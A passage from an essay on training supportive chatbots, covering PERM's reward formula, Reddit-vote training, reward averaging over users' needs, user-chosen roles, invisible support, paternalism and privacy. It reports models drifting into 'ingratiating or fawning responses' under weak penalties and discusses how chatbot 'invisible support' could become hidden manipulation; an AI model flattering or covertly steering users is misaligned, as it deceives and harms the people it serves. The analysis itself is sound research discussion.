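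The gains also depended on the benchmark. The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark that used the simulator model from training. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that this method raised the same starting model's score only from 60.1 to 61.8 out of 100 on a different benchmark.

PERM itself uses AI judges to score replies from several points of view. One judges whether the chatbot understood the person, one how well it expressed this, and one, called "reception", how the person would feel on reading the reply. The reward is

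r = 3 / (1/u + 1/e + 1/f) − λ(1 − b)

Here u, e and f are the scores for understanding, expression and reception, each between 0 and 1. A single low score lowers this kind of average more than it lowers an ordinary one. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.7. The score b comes from a "bystander" judge who ignores warmth and rates clarity, accuracy and objectivity, and λ sets how heavily a poor bystander score counts.

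A reply gets the top reception score only if it leaves the imagined user grateful and eager to continue. That is close to a measure of engagement. In the four-week UK trial, engagement rose with warmth, but health didn't improve. When the bystander penalty was weak, the model began to produce what the researchers call "ingratiating or fawning responses". A moderate penalty (λ = 0.5) gave the best overall results. As in OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, a signal based on pleasing people needed a different signal to restrain it.

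Simulated emotions can therefore have the same bias as immediate ratings, even though no real user gives a rating. They may still help teach a chatbot to find out what someone needs, provided developers check the simulator against real people's later outcomes.

### Community votes

Votes on public forums come from bystanders, who have less reason than the poster to want replies that agree with the post. *LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, to train a small model to prefer the kind of comment that received more votes. The training data paired comments in the top 2% by score with comments in the bottom 15% from the same discussion, with scores at least 15 points apart.

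Popular human advice is more varied than AI advice. Kumar and colleagues compared the two on 1,280 Reddit posts and classified 46% of the human replies as supportive in a way that also helped people think for themselves. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the share was between 91% and nearly 100%. Human advisers more often challenged the person who posted or simply gave practical help.

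But votes have biases of their own. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect popularity, writing style or "what feels good to bystanders". Kumar and colleagues add that votes can reward confidence, entertainment and sometimes cruelty. When they trained models to imitate the human replies directly, the models challenged people more, but often cynically. On posts where the human adviser had been constructively challenging, 57 to 68% of the models' replies were harsh and offered no way forward. In a separate study, 178 raters ranked these models above the original model only about a quarter of the time.

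Votes may therefore reduce the bias of users judging their own case, but they replace it with the tastes of an audience. Audiences can also favour comfort, as they did when Twitter users gained followers by reassuring people. And votes don't measure how the person who posted is doing now, which is a serious gap on a forum for people who are suicidal.

### Three signals applied to the four replies

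The table applies three of these signals to the replies in the running example. The scores are illustrative judgements based on published scales, not the output of a trained judge. Scores on Chi and colleagues' scale run from 0 (absent) to 4 and show the strongest behaviour in each group. PERM reception scores run from 1 to 5 and are given here for a user who is angry and hopes to hear that the friend is in the wrong.

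The hindsight rating also runs from 1 to 5 and depends on what the user learns over the next month. In one version, the user learns that the friend was going through a divorce and that her sister had organised the birthday dinner. In the other, the user learns that the friend had decided to end the friendship.

| Reply | Soothe / Reframe / Endorse | Reception, angry user | Hindsight, divorce | Hindsight, friendship over |
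|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 3 / 1 / 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Reframing | 1 / 3 / 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Endorsement | 2 / 0 / 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Practical help | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The reception score ranks endorsement highest, as an angry user's thumbs-up might. PERM's bystander judge would partly correct this, because its instructions penalise assumptions about people's intentions. The separate scores clearly identify the endorsement, but practical help gets zero on all of them, so a developer would need another score to measure its value.

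The hindsight rating depends on a fact that neither the user nor the chatbot knew at the time. Across many users, such ratings would show which reply tends to work out best. If most friends who go silent have troubles of their own, training would favour replies that reframe the silence and suggest getting in touch. That might be good general advice, but it would still fail the person whose friend had left.

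If the user is frightened that they caused the silence, rather than angry, the reframing reply might score 4 for reception, even though the message they typed could be exactly the same.

### Why one average score can't match support to need

A reward model that sees only the message has to average over everything the writer might need. If m is the message, y the reply and n the need, the best score it can learn is

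R(m, y) = Σ P(n | m) · s(n, y)

where s(n, y) is how good the reply is for someone with that need, and P(n | m) is the share of people sending that message who have it. Suppose that 60% of them need comfort and 40% need reframing. A reply that fits the need is worth 8 points and one that doesn't is worth 3. A reply that does some of each is worth 6.5 to everyone.

| What the chatbot does | Average benefit |
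|---|---|
| Always reframes | 5.0 |
| Always comforts | 6.0 |
| Always does some of each | 6.5 |
| Knows the need and matches it | 8.0 |

With these numbers, training would favor the mixed reply, which is a sensible compromise, but it would never reach 8, however many ratings the developer collected. Even perfect measurements of later outcomes wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the person, not the replies.

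The seriousness of this problem depends on how much a message reveals. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a small open model. They used its internal state before it replied to predict whether the popular human advice had been supportive, challenging or practical, counting enabling replies as supportive and cynical ones as challenging. The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 33% for guessing, but the model's own replies matched the human approach only 31% of the time. The difference was largest for posts where the human approach was to challenge. The predictions identified 75% of these posts, but the model challenged constructively in only 5% of them.

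The chatbot could therefore avoid some mismatches between support and need by using more of the information in the message. But popular advice shows what a community thought the writer needed, which may not be what would have helped. And if an angry person and a frightened one write the same words, no analysis of the text can tell them apart.

### Asking people, and letting them choose a role

A chatbot can ask, "Do you want to talk about how this feels, or work out what to do next?" In the example above, knowing the answer could gain the user up to 1.5 points over the mixed reply, so asking helps if the delay and annoyance take away less than that. Asking might especially help people who want support but are afraid to ask for it.

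Rating single replies discourages a chatbot from asking users what kind of support they want. The question hasn't helped yet when the user rates it, and a user in tears may give it a thumbs-down. In the example of the divorcing father, Anthropic's preference model gave the lower score to the reply that asked which approach felt right. A developer who wants a chatbot to ask such questions has to score the whole conversation, or give the reward model the user's answer when it scores the next reply.

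What people ask for may still differ from what they need. Someone who asks a chatbot at midnight to write an angry message might be better off without one. The studies of matching don't show how far a chatbot should follow stated wishes when it has reason to doubt them.

Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the chatbot's role. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them when it matters. If a user asked for help with a message at midnight, the concierge would write it, the collaborator might ask what the user hopes it will achieve, and the coach might suggest waiting until morning. When the chatbot pushes back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change its role.

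Including the AI's role in a reward model's input supplies some of the information the model otherwise lacks. A suggestion to wait would count as unhelpful from a concierge but might be good support from a coach. The developer would still need evidence that the coach's advice helps, because users who choose to be challenged may just enjoy the feeling of being tough on themselves.

People's needs also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of users who mentioned growing distress or lack of sleep while the chatbot stayed as enthusiastic as before. They suggest a chatbot should notice such patterns, slow down and ask whether the user wants a different kind of help.

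### Can an AI's help go unnoticed?

Much of the research on invisible support may not apply to chatbots, because their users have usually asked for help. Asking may involve some admission that they aren't coping, but advice they asked for doesn't imply that the adviser noticed a weakness.

Some other drawbacks of visible support may also be smaller when it comes from a chatbot. Few people are likely to feel they owe a chatbot a favour, and people in several of Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments worried less about being judged by an AI than by a human. But people also can't return a chatbot's help in any meaningful way, and being able to return help may have made support more welcome among the bar exam couples.

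Threats to people's confidence are the most likely to carry over to chatbots. A user who asks for help wording one sentence and gets a lecture on friendship might decide that they handle friendships badly. A chatbot could reduce this risk by answering the question, keeping advice light and letting users draw their own conclusions. It could also mention that long friendships often go through silent periods, if that is true, without presenting this as a treatment for the user's distress.

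Other forms of invisible support would require deception. Partners in the New Zealand study talked about their own similar difficulties, but a chatbot would have to invent such difficulties. The student in the speech experiments pretended to want advice for herself. A chatbot that claimed to be just chatting while it tried to change someone's mood would be hiding its purpose, and users who found out might trust it less when they needed it.

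Unnoticed help also conflicts with transparency. Anderson and colleagues want a chatbot to explain its reasons when it pushes back, but explanations make help more visible. One compromise might be for users to agree to the general aim beforehand, for example by choosing a mode meant to support their well-being. The chatbot then wouldn't need to label each helpful remark. We don't know whether this would keep the benefits of unnoticed help, because the studies of invisible support used human providers.

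Training on later outcomes could in principle reward help that users didn't notice, which training on helpfulness ratings can't. But a tactful remark and hidden manipulation would get the same outcome score if they lowered distress equally. A developer who trains on outcomes would therefore need a separate rule for honesty.

### Paternalism, values and privacy

Training a chatbot to give people replies other than those they rate highly means deciding that their ratings are wrong. An adult who wants sympathy after a bad day may have good reasons to want it, and may resent a chatbot that treats that wish as a symptom. The ListenerBot experiment shows that people's reactions can be right, since the replies they disliked also relieved less distress. The case for overriding users is strongest when evidence shows that a kind of reply leaves them or those around them worse off, and weak when a developer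 just prefers reframing to comfort.

Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose the well-being mode, see the reasons for any disagreement and be able to switch it off. They accept that defaults, labels and design can still steer people. These safeguards largely answer the objection, but making the mode optional also limits what it can achieve. People who most want a chatbot to take their side have little reason to turn it on, and everyone else will keep using the default. A company that earns more when people use its chatbot more also has little reason to promote a mode that, if it works, might leave them needing the chatbot less.

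Chi and colleagues' therapist instructions increased soothing and reduced endorsement without any retraining, which supports the view some people hold that companies could fix these problems through instructions and design alone. But in preliminary tests for the four-week UK trial, simulated users could talk a chatbot out of its instructed style. Anderson and colleagues argue that instructions will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. Developers can test directly how well a model follows its instructions when an upset user pushes for agreement.

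Long-term well-being also involves disputed values. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to repair a relationship, which is usually a good outcome but not if the other person is abusive. Someone who leaves a bad friendship may be lonelier after a month and much happier after a year. A developer has to decide when to measure the outcome, and users may reasonably disagree. Anderson and colleagues also want limits on harm to other people, but it is hard to see how a company could ask the silent friend how she was affected without revealing that the user had talked about her.

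Following up with users creates a privacy problem, because to ask about a crisis a month later, a company has to keep some link between that crisis and a person it can contact. Anderson and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. This protects users, but those who agree may be less distressed or more trusting than those who don't, so a chatbot trained on their answers might suit them better than the people who most need help.
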